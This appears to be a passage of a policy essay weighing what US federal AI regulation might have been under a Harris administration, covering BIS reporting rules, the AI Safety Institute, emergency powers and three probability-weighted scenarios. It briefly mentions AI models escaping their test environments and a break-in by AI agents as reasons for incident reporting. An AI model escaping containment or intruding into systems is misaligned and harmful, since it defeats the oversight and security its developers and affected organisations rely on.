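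The most promising bills were modest. In 2024 a Senate committee and a House committee each approved a bill that would have written the institute, or a similar body, into law but kept its testing voluntary. Large AI companies supported the idea, but both bills expired when that Congress ended. Some Republican legislators had linked the institute's work to censorship of conservative speech, according to DC Journal's *AI and the Incoming Administration*. Harris would have been asking those legislators to make permanent an agency that her own administration had created.

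Licensing had a few supporters in both parties. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed an independent body to license developers of advanced models. In September 2025 they introduced a bill to require Energy Department testing before deployment, but it has not become law.

In *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), Chatham House wrote that Congress would probably deadlock under Harris, leaving Commerce in charge. The election results support that. Republicans gained four Senate seats, for a total of 53. A Harris victory might have saved Democrats one or two of those seats, but probably not the majority, and most bills need 60 votes anyway. The House was close enough to go either way.

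The alternative was to make more use of existing statutes. *The White House*, part of the Center for American Progress's 2024 report *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, is the most detailed list of such ideas. The Center is a think tank close to the Democratic Party, and its former president Neera Tanden ran Biden's Domestic Policy Council, so the list had a good chance of being read. It was meant to start a discussion and does not show what Biden or Harris would have adopted.

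The Center's proposals on the Defense Production Act were the most practical. BIS planned to ask about models above a computing threshold, but the Center argued that the Act also let the president demand information about AI systems already on the market, once or repeatedly, on subjects well beyond the three in Biden's order. BIS could have used that authority to ask about incidents, or about powerful models trained with little computing. It would not have needed Congress to act, although the legal objections to the original reporting requirement would have applied with more force.

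The Center also suggested conditions on federal contractors, who employ one in five American workers. These concerned how employers use AI to hire, monitor and pay people, and had little to do with dangerous capabilities. Courts had recently blocked Biden's vaccination requirement for contractors in several states and his higher minimum wage for them in three, and the Center explained at some length why its proposal was different.

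The Center's most far-reaching suggestion was that the National Security Council decide in advance what kind of AI threat should make the president use emergency powers. One source of those powers, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, covers only threats that come wholly or largely from abroad. The Center thought an American model might qualify if it was trained or ran on foreign-made chips. Almost all advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, so on this reading the president could intervene against nearly any large model. That makes the argument hard to believe, because the same reasoning would cover most computers and phones, and a judge would want to know what the chips' foreign origin had to do with the danger.

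Still, an administration in an emergency acts first and defends itself in court later. In June 2026, Trump's officials barred foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable, although the US had no AI licensing law. A Harris administration might have done something similar, with or without a plan.

### Thin rules, or the base for later ones?

People who think little was lost can quote Buchanan, one of Biden's own officials, who said the administration had made "no AI regulation". In practice, the duties that section 4.2 created amounted to one survey. The two leading developers voluntarily let the government test their models, and continued to do so after the revocation. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, told Lawfare (2025) that Trump was returning to his first-term baseline, which Biden had built on without disrupting.

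Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had expected Trump to narrow the order's provisions and thought he was unlikely to drop them completely, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *How AI Policy Could Shake Out in a New Presidency*. Trump did revoke the order completely, but the outcome for the AI Safety Institute and its testing agreements was close to what Thierer predicted.

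This reading describes January 2025 well, but it is weaker for companies less cooperative than OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, and the quarterly rule would have required it to answer BIS's questions. Gavoor's baseline also had no instruction to survey AI developers, so Trump did take something away, even if the instruction had produced little by then.

The opposing argument is that the reports would have become more useful over time. Public Radio East (2024), carrying an NPR report a month before the revocation, said the order had "some teeth" because companies had to share test results. On this view, regular reporting mattered more than the first reports. BIS would have had staff who read the answers, contacts at each company and a regulation it could amend. Officials would have asked new questions when an answer surprised them, and after a few years they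 would have known enough to write sensible requirements.

Something like this has happened in the states, where New York and then Illinois started from California's law and each required a little more, all within about a year.

But those were legislatures, and BIS is an agency. Section 705 of the DPA allows reports and inspections, so BIS could have lowered its reporting threshold, asked companies to report incidents within days and sent inspectors to check the answers. It could not have used section 705 to order a company to run a test, hire an auditor or wait before a release. A Harris administration could therefore have expanded the reporting duty a good deal, but the effect would have been almost entirely to give the government more information.

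The argument also depends on officials having wanted to go further, and the evidence for that is mixed. Buchanan described what he had built as a foundation, but had no plan for what should follow. At CSIS he also said that companies did not want 50 different standards in the United States, and that he and Trump's team agreed on having a single one. A Democratic White House could also have discouraged strict state laws, though probably by offering a federal standard rather than by suing the states.

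### What the June 2026 order can show

Trump's June 2026 order, which invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities, is the nearest thing to a test of these arguments. It came two months after Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. The White House had revoked Biden's order and fought state AI laws, but it sought early access once models could find software flaws on a large scale.

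That is decent evidence that a Harris administration would have done at least as much. Its officials would have faced the same models at about the same time, with an AI Safety Institute they liked and companies already used to answering questions from BIS. They would not have had to overcome opposition from David Sacks, who opposed even a voluntary review with a long waiting period.

It is also evidence that a shock of this size does not by itself create a legal duty. Trump's advisers shortened the review, kept it voluntary and added a clause against licensing. Some of the pressure came from technology companies that would also have lobbied Harris. She would have been more sympathetic to regulation, but she would not have had any more power to impose it.

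Republicans in Congress mostly accepted a review of new models from Trump, but many would have called the same review censorship or socialism under Harris, so the order is not evidence of what they would have done under her. It is also not evidence that reporting leads to access. The government got early access to models in 2026 without any reporting rule, which counts somewhat against the idea that the reports were a necessary first step. Trump's policy also went beyond the draft that BIS published under Biden, because it asked for the models themselves.

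### Three scenarios

The percentages below are judgments, not calculations. They assume that Harris won, kept the 2023 order and faced roughly the same advances in AI.

| Scenario | Federal duties on developers in late 2026 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Answer a BIS survey when one arrives; perhaps a license to export the best closed weights | About 25 percent |
| Middle | Quarterly reports to BIS; a license to export the best closed weights; perhaps reports on foreign training runs in US clouds | About 65 percent |
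| High | Compulsory government testing or a license before release, in addition to the reports | About 10 percent |

In the low scenario, the quarterly reporting rule never takes effect. BIS might have kept postponing it to prioritize chip controls, as it seems to have done in late 2024, or a court might have struck it down. The more likely cause is the DPA's renewal, which was due by 30 September 2025. A Republican Senate could have demanded an end to AI reporting in exchange for its votes, and Harris might well have agreed because she would have wanted the DPA for weapons and medical supplies. BIS could then have surveyed developers only if the renewed Act still allowed it. Testing would have stayed voluntary, so the result would look a lot like the present, with more sympathetic officials.

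In the middle scenario, BIS finishes the quarterly rule in 2025. After Mythos and the Hugging Face intrusion, it adds questions about incidents and models that escape their test environments, and perhaps a deadline of a few days for reporting serious cases. Most large developers sign testing agreements with the AI Safety Institute, because they gain little by refusing when they must answer the government anyway. Early access to models with dangerous hacking abilities is still voluntary. This is the most likely outcome because it needs no new law, BIS had already written the main text, and the companies had objected to the rule's details but not its purpose.

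Federal reports might have replaced some of the state ones. California's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and he would have found it easier to veto SB 53 a year later if the federal government had already been collecting similar information. In that case, the federal government would have received more answers in confidence, but the public would have seen fewer published summaries.

In the **high** case, Congress passes a statute, or Harris successfully uses emergency powers to hold back a model. The events of 2026 would have helped, since a break-in by AI agents is easier to explain to voters than a computing threshold. But a testing law would have needed several Republican senators to give a Democratic president power over an industry that was spending hundreds of billions of dollars. Even the FRONTIER Act, which is mainly about disclosure, has not passed. The president's party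 usually loses seats in midterms, so under Harris the large Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 would probably not have existed, and a bill that failed in 2026 would have faced a more hostile Congress the next year.
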